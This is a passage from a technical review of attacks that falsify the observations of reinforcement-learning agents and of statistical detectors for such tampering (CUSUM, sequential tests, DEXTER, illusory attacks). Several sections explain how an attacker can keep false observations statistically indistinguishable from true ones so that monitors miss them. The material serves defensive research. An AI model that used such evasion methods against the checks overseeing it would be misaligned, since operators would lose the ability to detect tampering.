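Altered readings can pass a check of their values but fail a check of how they change over time. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on a simulated agent that charges and discharges a building's battery to reduce the building's use of grid electricity. The agent receives 31 values every hour, including temperature, sunlight and electricity price. Many of these values come from recordings of real homes.

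The researchers limited the change in most values to 3% of their range. They then compared a year of altered observations with the originals using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that estimates whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The altered observations were closer to the originals than two random halves of the clean data were to each other. Yet the building's electricity consumption rose by nearly 10%, cancelling most of the savings such an agent normally achieves.

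Stronger attacks were easier to notice. One attack chose the most harmful action at every step and more than tripled consumption, but it had to change the reported temperature by several degrees each hour. An attack that only tried to change the agent's action succeeded on about 99% of steps but raised consumption only slightly, because many of the new actions were almost as good as the old ones.

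When the researchers applied the same test to the changes from one hour to the next, it clearly separated the altered data from the clean data. The attack calculates each alteration independently, so it can shift consecutive readings in opposite directions and make the change between them too large. This is encouraging for transition detectors, which are designed to detect this kind of inconsistency.

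The researchers did not test whether a detector could catch individual false readings. About 97.6% of the hourly changes in the altered data were within the range of the clean data, so most would look ordinary on their own. The test for a difference between the two datasets also had an unrealistic advantage, because it compared the false readings with the true readings for the same hours. An operator could only compare them with earlier data, and weather and consumption change with the seasons. The test often classified even two clean months as different distributions.

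### Attacks on learned models of the environment

Many transition detectors rely on a network that predicts what the environment will do next. Some agents use similar networks, called world models, to plan their actions. Two studies from 2026 show that small changes to camera images can badly mislead these agents.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-family agents, which learn to act by training on their own predictions, on 20 simulated robot and control tasks. Attacks that searched for harmful changes lowered performance far more than random noise of the same size.

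Zhang and colleagues compared five goals for the attack. One was to increase the conflict between what the world model predicted and what it inferred from the new image, which should also make the attack visible to a detector that flags surprising observations. This goal did the most damage in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with 32 for attacks on the agent's estimate of future reward and 28 for attacks that made its choice of action more random. The most harmful changes therefore need not be the most surprising, though the researchers did not measure how surprising each attack was.

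Altering the first half of an episode generally did more harm than altering the second half, because the agent remembers what it has seen and early errors persist. Altering every second image still did substantial damage, but when the attack altered only every fourth or sixth image, performance was close to that under random noise. This suggests that the clean images in between helped the agent recover. A detector that predicts from earlier readings could have the same kind of persistent error.

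Simple filters, such as image compression, restored only part of the lost performance, and less of it when the attack took the filter into account. In a cart-and-pole task, filtering also risked blurring the thin pole that the agent needed to see.

In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined how much the result of such a test depends on the effort behind the attack. Their program automatically searches through types of attack and their settings, starting from what worked on similar tasks. Against the agent DreamerV3, it caused roughly twice the normalised loss of reward caused by the better of two simpler search methods (1.03 versus 0.50 on Atari games, and 0.68 versus 0.35 on control tasks). It found the most harmful attack on 42 of the 46 tasks.

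The search took longer than the simpler methods, about twice as long on the control tasks, so some of the improvement may come from extra computing time. Either way, an agent or detector that withstands one fixed attack may fail against a better search. Guo and colleagues scored attacks by their damage, speed and consistency, not by whether a detector would notice them. Both studies attacked agents and did not measure detectors' vulnerability, though their results suggest that a detector's predictions may be vulnerable too.

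### Policies that tolerate small errors

One reply to these results is that a detector doesn't need to catch small changes if the agent can tolerate them. The belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning that Venkatesh and colleagues studied works this way. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and a standard agent takes the action with the highest value. A pessimistic agent keeps a set M of all the states it could be in, and takes the action whose worst value over that set is highest:

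a = argmax over a of [ min over m in M of Q(m, a) ]

Suppose the delivery robot's sensor is exact, but an attacker can change the reading by up to 0.5 metres. Driving on is worth 10 if the obstacle is at least 20 metres away and −50 if it is closer, while braking is always worth 8. At a reading of 20.3, a standard agent drives on. A pessimistic agent considers every distance from 19.8 to 20.8, finds that driving on could be worth −50, and brakes, which keeps it safe from this attacker even if the detector never raises an alarm.

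Earlier readings can make the agent less cautious. If the previous reading was 21.6 and the robot has since moved one metre, the true distance must now be between 20.1 and 21.1. The current reading narrows this to between 20.1 and 20.8, so the robot can safely drive on. If no distance fitted both readings, at least one would have broken the assumed limit, and the agent could treat this as an alarm.

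Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether the protection comes from pessimistic training or from pessimistic decisions. They trained agents with and without worst-case values, then tested each one on two grid-navigation tasks and CartPole, choosing actions either by the worst-case rule or by highest value. Most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule during operation. Agents that trained under attack but took the action with the highest value did about as well as ordinary Q-learning agents. Changing how the agent is trained therefore doesn't remove the need to search the set at every decision.

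The worst-case rule can also make the agent too cautious when nobody is attacking. In one of the grid tasks, the set of possible states rarely shrank to one, so the agent kept guarding against dangers that weren't there. The robot in the example is also too cautious when it brakes for 8 points although it could safely have earned 10.

In the building study, Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained an agent against a learned attacker, which reduced the harm from every attack they tried. But the agent used more electricity in normal operation, and under some attacks it still used more than an agent without this training. Limiting the agent to 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging, instead of a continuous range, was simpler and worked better. The hidden attack then raised consumption by about 3% instead of nearly 10%, and normal performance was almost the same.

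### Where both defences fail

Some perturbations can be too large for a tolerant policy to withstand but too small for a detector to catch reliably. Suppose the policy withstands shifts of up to 1σ, and the detector is the ideal one from the first table. The detector still misses 56% of shifts of 1.5σ and 36% of shifts of 2σ. A developer can narrow this range by making the policy tolerate larger shifts, but the agent then becomes more cautious.

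Large but plausible changes are a more serious problem. Venkatesh and colleagues say that attacks based on diffusion models fall outside the limits their agents assume. Such an attack can remove a pedestrian from a car's camera image and still leave the image looking entirely real.

Sun and colleagues tested their diffusion attack on agents with various defences. In Freeway, an agent scores about 34 when it isn't attacked. One of the defended agents in that game combined image clean-up with a pessimistic policy. Two anomaly detectors measured how much consecutive frames differed.

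| Attack on Freeway | Did the detectors flag it? | Defended agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pixel changes (three attacks) | One of the three | 30.0 to 30.8 |
| Larger pixel changes (four attacks) | Yes, all four | 28.5 to 29.4 |
| Slight rotation or shift of the whole picture | No | 26.8 to 27.2 |
| Generated frames that follow the real history | No | 21.8 |
| Generated frames that follow an invented history | No | 10.6 |

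The first row supports the case for tolerant policies, since the detectors missed two of the attacks but the agent lost little. The last two rows show the gap, since both detectors missed generated frames that changed the agent's estimate of what was on the road.

Defences still reduced the damage in Freeway. When every frame followed the real history but contained false details, an undefended agent's score fell to about 1, while five defended agents scored between 10 and 22. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, no defended agent scored above −14 under the same attack.

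The two detectors were fairly weak because they measured only the size of the change between frames and ignored the agent's actions. Sun and colleagues also report only whether each attack set off an alarm, not how often. A discriminator that receives (o, a, o') might detect that a pedestrian has vanished between two frames, and Sun and colleagues accept that sudden disappearances may leave inconsistencies that a well-informed detector could find. The invented history avoids this weakness because its frames are consistent with each other. But it drifts from the real situation, so a single trusted observation of the true state could expose it.

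## How much does evidence from many steps help?

Even the ideal one-step detector misses a shift of half a standard deviation 87% of the time. But if an attacker keeps up the shift, every step leaves a little evidence, and a detector can add it up. Adding up evidence works well against small, lasting changes if the agent can survive until the detector has enough. It works poorly against an attack on a few chosen steps, and it fails when the one-step scores contain no evidence.

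### How many steps does a small shift need?

For the same sensor as before, the gap r between reading and prediction has standard deviation σ, and the attack adds δ to every reading. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging n gaps reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n, but the attack still shifts the average by δ.

For 5% false alarms, the threshold on the average must be 1.645σ/√n. To catch 95% of attacks, δ must lie another 1.645σ/√n above the threshold. This gives

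n = (3.29 σ/δ)²

A shift of 0.5σ therefore needs 44 steps, and a shift of 0.1σ needs 1,083. Halving the shift quadruples the number of steps.

A detector doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each step, it adds the log density ratio, here with the attack on top so that a positive number counts as evidence of an attack:

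ℓ = log [density under attack / density when clean] = (2δr − δ²) / (2σ²)

The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches log[(1 − β)/α], where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and β is the accepted risk of a miss. It declares the data clean when the sum falls to log[β/(1 − α)]. With both risks at 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94.

For a shift of 0.5σ, a clean step lowers the sum by 0.125 on average and an attacked step raises it by the same amount. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 21 steps on average, half as many as the fixed test. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) gives a general saving of 36% to 75%, which is larger when the accepted risks are smaller.

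The true average is slightly above 21 because the sum usually overshoots a threshold instead of landing on it. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that, for the same reason, the thresholds don't strictly guarantee the two error rates. But in its simulation with bell-curve noise, both were lower than intended.

### Attacks that start partway through

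Wald's test assumes that the data are either clean or attacked from the first step, but an attacker can start later. If a detector kept adding up log-likelihood ratios, 400 clean steps would take the sum to about −50, and it would take another 400 steps of a 0.5σ attack just to bring it back to zero.

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

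W = max(0, previous W + ℓ)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The table shows a detector tuned to a shift of 1σ, so ℓ is the gap, measured in units of σ, minus 0.5. The attack begins at step 5.

| Step | Gap, in σ | ℓ | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −2.0 | 0 |
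| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

With a threshold of 3, CUSUM raises an alarm at step 9. The plain sum has reached only 1.3 by then, and no single gap exceeds the one-step threshold of 1.645σ.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the theory behind this method. If the operator accepts one false alarm every T clean steps on average, a threshold of log T is high enough, and the average delay is roughly

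delay ≈ log T / D

where D is the KL divergence of the attacked readings from the clean ones, here δ²/(2σ²). No detector can do much better when false alarms have to be very rare. The next table sets T at 10,000 steps, or 20 CartPole episodes, and compares CUSUM with a detector that judges each step alone.

| Lasting shift | Average delay, one-step detector | Approximate delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
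| 0.1σ | 6,800 steps | 1,840 steps |
| 0.5σ | 1,550 steps | 74 steps |
| 1σ | 305 steps | 18 steps |
| 3σ | 4 steps | 2 steps |

Memory helps most with shifts in the middle of this range. With or without memory, a detector catches a 3σ shift almost immediately and doesn't catch a 0.1σ shift before the episode ends.

Individual runs can differ a lot from the average. In a simulated example from Xie and colleagues, a 0.1σ shift began at step 500, and CUSUM detected it 60 steps later, but with a threshold of only 2. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at step 112.

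### Feeding a discriminator's logits into the sum

A discriminator's logit estimates the log density ratio with the clean data's density in the numerator, so a developer can use its negative as ℓ. But small constant errors in the logit add up over many steps, even though they don't matter to an alarm that uses only one step.

Training with three negatives for every clean tuple lowers each logit by log 3, or 1.1. In the 0.5σ example, the average clean step would then raise the sum by almost 1 instead of lowering it by 0.125, and CUSUM would cross a threshold of 9.2 after about ten clean steps. To correct this, the developer has to add log 3 back to every logit. A trained network may also have other errors, and a bias of only 0.2 per step would make the sum drift upwards on clean data.

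A deeper problem is that the logit compares clean data with the negatives, not with the real attack. The sum rises during an attack only if the attacked readings are closer, in KL divergence, to the negatives than to the clean data. For example, if a detector is tuned to shifts of 1σ and the attacker shifts readings by 0.4σ, the sum falls by an average of 0.1 per step.

The mismatch is much worse when the negatives are random noise. Suppose they are spread evenly over a range 100σ wide. The average ℓ is then −3.19 on clean steps and −3.06 under a 0.5σ attack, so the sum falls in both cases and CUSUM stays near zero.

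The difference of 0.13 is still usable. The version of CUSUM in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the moon-lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, subtracts the average clean score and a small extra amount, called slack:

W = max(0, previous W + score − clean average − slack)

A slack of 0.06 would make the sum drift down on clean steps and up under attack. Without slack, the sum has no drift on clean steps but can still rise by chance, so a longer episode needs a higher threshold.

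Even so, these scores contain less evidence than the ideal ones. They depend on the squared gap, which doesn't show that the attacked readings all err in the same direction. A fixed-length test on these scores would need about 430 steps to find a 0.5σ shift, compared with 44 for a test that keeps the sign.

The contents of the tuple also matter, because summing whole-tuple logits can make one unfamiliar situation look like overwhelming evidence of an attack. In the earlier CartPole example, a correct tuple near the end of the track had a density ratio of 0.2 because the agent seldom went there. Each such step adds log 5, or 1.6, to the sum, so six clean steps there would set off an alarm.

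Xie and colleagues give a version of CUSUM for readings that depend on earlier ones. It uses the probability of each new reading given those before it. Shuffled negatives isolate the dynamics term, which fits this version if the observation o and action a contain everything relevant about the past.

The sample sizes above assume independent noise. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) notes that Wald's formula for the expected number of steps requires independent, identically distributed data. Positively correlated errors provide less information per step. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, detecting a 0.5σ shift takes about 820 steps instead of 44.

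### Has the agent failed by then?

In CartPole, 44 steps last 0.88 seconds, but with the standard constants, pushing the cart in one direction tips a balanced pole past 12 degrees in about nine steps. Detecting a shift of 0.1σ takes 1,083 steps, more than two full episodes. In the robot-arm tests by Haider and colleagues, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before a drop, so a detector with a delay of 74 steps would help only if the attack began well before the drop.

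A small shift may also do little harm while the evidence builds up. Sequential testing is most useful against slow damage, such as a little electricity wasted in a building every hour.

An attacker can instead alter only the steps that matter. The delivery robot should brake 20 metres from an obstacle, and the attacker adds half a metre, or 0.5σ, to the one reading that decides whether it brakes. If the detector could identify that reading and tested only it on each approach, it would need 44 approaches to detect the attack, and by then the robot would have braked late about 26 times instead of 18. If the detector adds up the evidence from all 50 readings in each approach, the altered reading contributes +0.125 on average and the other 49 together contribute about −6.1, so CUSUM returns to zero between attacks.

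A CUSUM tuned to a lasting shift drifts downwards whenever the attacker alters fewer than half of the steps. A test that allows for occasional attacks needs far more data. If the attacker shifts a random tenth of the readings by 0.5σ, the average reading moves by only 0.05σ, and a test of the average needs about 4,300 steps. About 430 of those steps are attacked, ten times as many as the test needs when the attacker shifts every reading.

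Summing can also understate one large change. A reading 5σ too high adds only 2.4 to a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5σ, far below a threshold of 9.2, although a one-step detector would flag it immediately. According to Xie and colleagues, a one-step test of the density ratio has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. An operator can run both kinds of detector side by side, but must then divide the permitted false alarms between them.

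### The price of many looks

With a false-positive rate of 1% per step, 500 independent steps have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Testing in blocks of 44 steps lowers this chance but does not eliminate it. A 500-step episode contains 11 full blocks, and if each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 43%.

A one-step detector has to raise its threshold from 2.33σ to 4.11σ to bring the risk of a false alarm down to 1% for the whole episode. It then catches a 3σ shift on 13% of attacked steps instead of 75%. In practice, false alarms often cluster, so fewer episodes would contain one than these figures suggest, but the developer has to measure how many do on whole clean episodes.

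Lowering the false alarm rate hurts CUSUM less, because its threshold grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. At one false alarm in 10,000 steps, about 5% of 500-step episodes contain one. Reducing this to about 1% requires a rate of one false alarm in 50,000 steps, which raises the threshold from 9.2 to 10.8 and the delay in detecting a 0.5σ shift from about 74 steps to 87.

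### Averaging recent scores

A simpler way to combine evidence is to average the latest scores. ACTI, which came first in the larger of the two comparisons by Mittag and colleagues, averages over 20 steps. They tested different window lengths at the middle of five severity levels. Lengthening the window from one step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. They note that windows of five or ten steps give faster alarms than 20.

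The delay grew by only four steps because an average can cross its threshold before the window is full of faulty scores. If clean scores average 1, faulty ones average 3 and the threshold is 1.5, about five faulty steps in a 20-step window are enough to reach it.

The improvement is much smaller than it would be if the scores were independent. Averaging 20 independent, normally distributed scores would have raised an AUROC of 0.929 to almost exactly 1. One likely reason is that consecutive errors are similar, so 20 scores contain much less than 20 times the evidence of one. The figure is also an average over faults and environments, and some faults may leave little evidence at any step.

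CUSUM itself did badly in the same study when Mittag and colleagues applied it directly to the sensor readings, with an AUROC of 0.740 and an average delay of 182.5 steps. This version added up how far each reading was from its overall average in clean data, rather than from a prediction. A robot's readings can stay above or below their average for a long time in normal operation, so this sum can grow without any fault.

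### Noise that changes its pattern but not its size

Adding scores can't recover information that the scores never contained. Suppose a sensor's errors on six clean steps are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. A smudge on the lens then makes neighbouring errors similar, so the next six are +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1. The errors add up to 0 and their squares add up to 6 in both cases, because only the order has changed. To detect the change, a detector has to compare neighbouring errors, for example by multiplying each by the next. These products add up to −3 in the clean sequence and +3 in the smudged one.

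Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built tests around this weakness. They first trained agents with random noise that was independent from step to step. At a random moment in each test episode, they made the noise depend on its own past while keeping its magnitude the same:

new noise = φ × earlier noise + a fresh random amount

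The earlier noise came from either one or two steps before. In the illustrations, φ is 0.95, so the noise changes slowly. Some tests added the noise to the readings, and others added it to the environment's state.

PEDM, the detector that samples possible next observations, averaged an AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the readings and 0.57 when it affected the state. Such noise may even lower PEDM's prediction error, because the change between two consecutive readings looks more accurate than usual when both err by almost the same amount. Nasvytis and colleagues counted a consistent fall in the score as a detection too, so their AUROCs can't drop below 0.5. An operator who raises an alarm only on high scores would do worse.

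Their own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten readings of each sensor. It calculates hundreds of statistics for each sensor, including the number of peaks, the strength of different frequencies and the correlation between readings at different time lags. An isolation forest for each sensor then scores how unusual the statistics are, and DEXTER averages these scores. It trains only on normal episodes, so nobody has to specify in advance which patterns to look for.

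A second version, DEXTER+C, subtracts the average clean score from each score and feeds the results into CUSUM. PEDM+C does the same with PEDM, for comparison. The table gives AUROCs for the scores and average detection times for the CUSUM versions. A detection time of about 200 steps means that the detector hardly ever raised an alarm before the episode ended.

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | PEDM+C | DEXTER+C |
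|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise signal, one-step pattern | 0.51 | 0.89 | 200 steps | 20 steps |
| CartPole readings, medium noise, one-step pattern | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 steps | 13 steps |
| Acrobot readings, medium noise, two-step pattern | 0.54 | 0.91 | 197 steps | 14 steps |
| Reacher readings, medium noise, one-step pattern | 0.84 | 0.91 | 19 steps | 20 steps |
| Reacher readings, medium noise, two-step pattern | 0.51 | 0.63 | 194 steps | 197 steps |
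| CartPole, strong outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 step | 200 steps |

On the pure noise signal, accumulating PEDM's scores over a whole episode did not help, because the individual scores were no better than chance. The observations still contained evidence, however. If φ is 0.95 and the noise's spread is unchanged, a CUSUM designed for the pattern would gain about 1.2 per step and reach a threshold of 9.2 in about eight steps.

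The two Reacher rows suggest that a one-step predictor can use a pattern that links neighbouring readings but not one that skips a step. PEDM found only the first, and a model of (o, a, o') can't represent the second. A discriminator that receives only this tuple would have the same limit, unless the developer includes earlier readings in o.

DEXTER has the opposite weakness. When a strong outside force changed how CartPole moves, PEDM detected the change almost immediately, but DEXTER+C never detected it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using the two detectors together.

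DEXTER+C's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Its threshold, set from the largest sum in each calibration episode, was meant to cause false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. However, the published pseudocode keeps the sum at or above zero during operation but not during calibration. If three clean steps contribute −3, +1 and +1, the calibration sum never rises above zero, while the operating sum reaches 2. A threshold computed this way would be too low and cause false alarms in more than 1% of clean episodes.

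Mittag and colleagues later tested both versions on ordinary faults. DEXTER's average delay was 46 steps and DEXTER+C's was 132, but the two figures are hard to compare because DEXTER+C's threshold was much stricter. It was set from the highest sum in each clean episode, whereas DEXTER's allowed false alarms on about 5% of clean steps. DEXTER was also slow to run, taking between 4 and 117 milliseconds to score one transition, depending on the number of readings, compared with 20 milliseconds for a CartPole step.

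DEXTER also failed on the moon lander's delayed readings, with an AUROC of 0.508, because it doesn't receive the actions that would reveal the delay.

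## Can false observations be statistically identical to true ones?

In some environments, false observations can be statistically identical to true ones. If every combination of observations and actions is as likely under attack as without one, no detector that sees only observations and actions can do better than guessing, even with more data or a better network. Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues made an early form of this argument in *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (2022) and developed it in later versions, up to 2024, titled *Illusory Attacks*. The limit applies only to readings the attacker controls, so a sensor the attacker can't alter can make detection possible again.

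### Why no test beats guessing

The detector bases its decision on the sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Let P be the distribution of these sequences without an attack and P′ their distribution during one. If P and P′ are equal, any detection rule raises an alarm equally often with and without an attack. A detector with a false-positive rate of 3% per episode then catches 3% of attacked episodes, and its AUROC is 0.5.

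When the two distributions differ slightly, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV), as in the delivery robot example. With α for the false-positive rate and β for the share of missed attacks, this means

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P, P′)

*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), a paper on privacy for AI agents, proves an equivalent result. An observer who must say which of two equally likely distributions produced a record is right with probability at most ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. If TV is zero, the observer can do no better than chance.

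Franzmeyer and colleagues define their attacks with the KL divergence instead. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2), so α + β ≥ 1 − √(KL / 2)

With a KL divergence of 0.02 per episode, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. A detector that flags 3% of clean episodes would therefore catch at most 13% of attacked ones. With a KL divergence of zero, the false-positive rate α and the miss rate β add up to at least 1. They don't have to be one half each, since a detector that never raises an alarm has an α of 0 and a β of 1.

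The KL divergence adds up over independent episodes. After 100 episodes at 0.02 each, it reaches 2, and the inequality no longer rules out a perfect detector. A small divergence therefore only delays detection, but if the divergence is zero, no number of episodes makes detection possible.

The KL divergence between true and false observations also adds up over steps. An attacker who adds a constant shift to a noisy reading would have to keep the shift under about 0.9% of the noise's standard deviation to keep the total below 0.02 over a 500-step episode. A false sequence that follows the environment's own rules can be much further from the truth without adding to the divergence.

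### Three checks, of which a one-step discriminator makes two

In an environment where clean sensors report the full state, the probability of a record is a product:

P(record) = p(o₀) · π(a₀ | o₀) · p(o₁ | o₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | o₁) · p(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · …

The policy's factors, π, stay the same during an attack, so the attacker only has to get the observation factors right. The 2023 version of *Illusory Attacks* accordingly gives a detector three things to check:

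- the environment can produce each observation;
- each observation follows the previous observation and action with the correct probability, with the start of an episode counted as a step from nothing;
- once the previous observation and action are known, the next observation does not depend on anything earlier.

A one-step discriminator can't detect dependence on earlier history, because it receives only one tuple at a time. Suppose a signal lamp is red or green with equal probability at every step, whatever the agent does. An attacker picks two colours at random at the start of each episode and reports them alternately, for example red, green, red, green. Every pair of neighbouring colours still has a probability of 1/4, as in the clean environment. Even a discriminator trained on this very attack would have a D* of 0.5 for every tuple, and its logits would sum to zero.

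A detector that uses the reading from two steps earlier, such as a discriminator with earlier readings in o, would quickly detect the pattern. In ten clean readings, the chance that each of the last eight matches the one two steps before it is 1 in 256. In a partially observable environment, clean observations also depend on history, so the detector has to learn which kind of dependence is normal.

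### An example with two starting states

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate an undetectable attack with an environment that has two starting states, here called A and B. It starts in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses an action, and the right action depends on the state.

Without an attack, the expected return is 1. The returns in the paper fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and nothing for a wrong action:

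1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

The most harmful attack always swaps the two reports, so the agent always chooses the wrong action and its return is 0. However, the swap also makes the agent read "A" in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. A single episode gives only weak evidence of this change, since the best test is right two times in three. Wald's sequential test would need about 12 episodes on average to keep the false-alarm and missed-attack rates at 5% each.

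To avoid detection altogether, the attacker always reports A as B, but reports B as A only half the time.

| True state | Report | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent reads "A" in a third of episodes and "B" in two thirds, exactly as it would without an attack. Its expected return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. This attack does a sixth of a point less damage than the full swap, but it cannot be detected from the reports and actions, no matter how many episodes are observed.

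The attacker can falsify more reports when the starting state is more random. To keep the proportions unchanged, the attacker must report a B as A for every A it reports as B, so the share of false reports can be at most twice the probability of the rarer state. In this example, that limit is two thirds. If A had a probability of 1%, the attacker could falsify at most 2% of reports.

### Perfect and approximate illusory attacks

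The different versions of *Illusory Attacks* define three kinds of attack:

- A perfect illusory attack leaves the distribution of records exactly as it is in the clean environment, so the KL divergence is zero.
- A transition-consistent attack produces observations that follow each other according to the clean environment's rules, but the first observation can have the wrong distribution.
- An ε-illusory attack keeps the KL divergence at or below a chosen limit, ε.

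False observations can follow the environment's transitions without being statistically identical to true ones. For example, an attacker might begin every false sequence from the same ordinary starting observation. A detector that checks only transitions would miss this, but an operator who compared many episodes would find that one starting observation was too common.

False observations can be statistically identical to true ones only if the attacker has some randomness to exploit, and symmetry often supplies it. In CartPole, each starting reading is equally likely to be 0.03 or −0.03. An attacker can report the mirror image of the true start, and then report what CartPole's rules would produce from there, given the agent's actions. The agent sees an ordinary episode and balances the reported pole while the real one falls. Attackers can also exploit random transitions. If a valve sticks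 one time in ten, the attacker can report "open" when it sticks and "closed" some of the times it opens, so that "closed" still makes up a tenth of the reports.

In some environments, false observations cannot be statistically identical to true ones. Suppose every episode starts in the same state, the sensors are exact, and the dynamics are deterministic. Each sequence of actions then has only one possible sequence of observations, so any false reading after those actions has zero probability in the clean environment.

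An early experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues shows how such limits restrain an attacker. In a small grid world with deterministic moves, the attacker tried to lure the agent into lava by misreporting the agent's position, but lost reward for any impossible observation. It found a consistent false route into the lava from one starting cell, but no such route existed from another, and there it left the observations unchanged.

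### What the experiments found

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks: CartPole, a swinging pendulum, the one-legged robot Hopper and the running robot HalfCheetah. The table gives the share of episodes that the detector flagged, followed by the agent's average return. The figures come from the 2023 version, in which the detector was a network that predicts the next reading.

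| Task | No attack | Standard attack | Transition-consistent attack | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 97.7%, −1,387 | 4.9%, −1,170 | 3.6%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.1%, 500 | 99.7%, 9 | 3.7%, 9 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 97.1%, −1,644 | 4.7%, −179 | 3.3%, 6 |
| Hopper | 3.4%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 3.5%, −158 | 3.2%, 679 |

The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory requires. The 2024 version combined PEDM's scores with CUSUM and set the detector to flag 3% of clean episodes. The detector again caught nearly all standard attacks but few illusory ones.

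The result for transition-consistent attacks is weaker evidence because it depends on the detector. Both detectors scored how each observation followed from the one before, which these attacks get right. Neither was designed to check whether the starting observations occurred with the right frequencies over many episodes.

In CartPole, the transition-consistent attack stayed hidden and did as much damage as the standard attack, with both reducing the return from 500 to 9. In HalfCheetah, it did much less damage than the standard attack, though the robot still lost all of its normal return. The perfect attack did the least harm in Hopper. It isn't designed to choose harmful readings, and the researchers suspect that Hopper's foot moves in much the same way whatever the robot observes.

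Making the agent more tolerant of false readings helped little. Under the transition-consistent attack in CartPole, an agent trained against a learned attacker scored about 10. Another defence, which adds random noise to the readings to smooth the agent's decisions, raised the score to 24.

The ten graduate-level students in the study also failed to recognise the illusory attacks. They watched an introductory video of each system, then 18 clips of the pendulum and 24 of CartPole, and judged whether each clip showed the same system as the introductory video.

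| Clip | Share judged not to be the same system |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34% |
| Standard attack, learned | 81% |
| Standard attack, smallest change (CartPole only) | 83% |
| Illusory attack | 32% |

The study collected only about a hundred judgements each of clean and illusory clips, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long. The participants rejected a third of the clean clips, so they would have been poor monitors in any case.

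All four tasks are small simulations, and the attacker had access to their exact dynamics. Attacking a camera-equipped robot would require false images that respond correctly to each of the robot's movements. Sun and colleagues took a step in this direction by generating video frames from an invented history, but nobody has shown that such frames are statistically identical to real ones.

It's also hard to verify how closely an approximate attack matches the true distribution of observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of a standard density estimate shrinks only in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data in four dimensions and 16 times as much in twelve. A defender estimating the density ratio faces the same difficulty.

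In the CartPole attack, an operator would eventually find out in another way that something was wrong, but too late to keep the pole from falling. The real episode ends after about 30 steps because the pole has fallen, although the reported pole is still upright.

### When the attacker has to learn the environment

Few real attackers know a system's dynamics exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who first watches the system and estimates its transition probabilities. The attacker then takes over the controls and sends the agent false states generated from those estimates.

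The agent in this setting has no model of the dynamics. It has only the learned action values Q(s, a) and a value V(s) for each state. If the values are correct, Q(s, a) equals the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The detector therefore calculates the deviation at each step,

deviation = Q(s, a) − reward − γV(s')

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It averages the deviations separately for each pair of state and action, which removes the random variation, and raises an alarm if any well-measured average is too large.

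Suppose the agent's Q-values are off by at most e. Without an attack, no average deviation exceeds (1 + γ)e in the long run. During an attack, the averages also contain the effect of the attacker's wrong probabilities. Let Φ be the smallest such effect over all states and actions. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the detector can guarantee both detection and no false alarms if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

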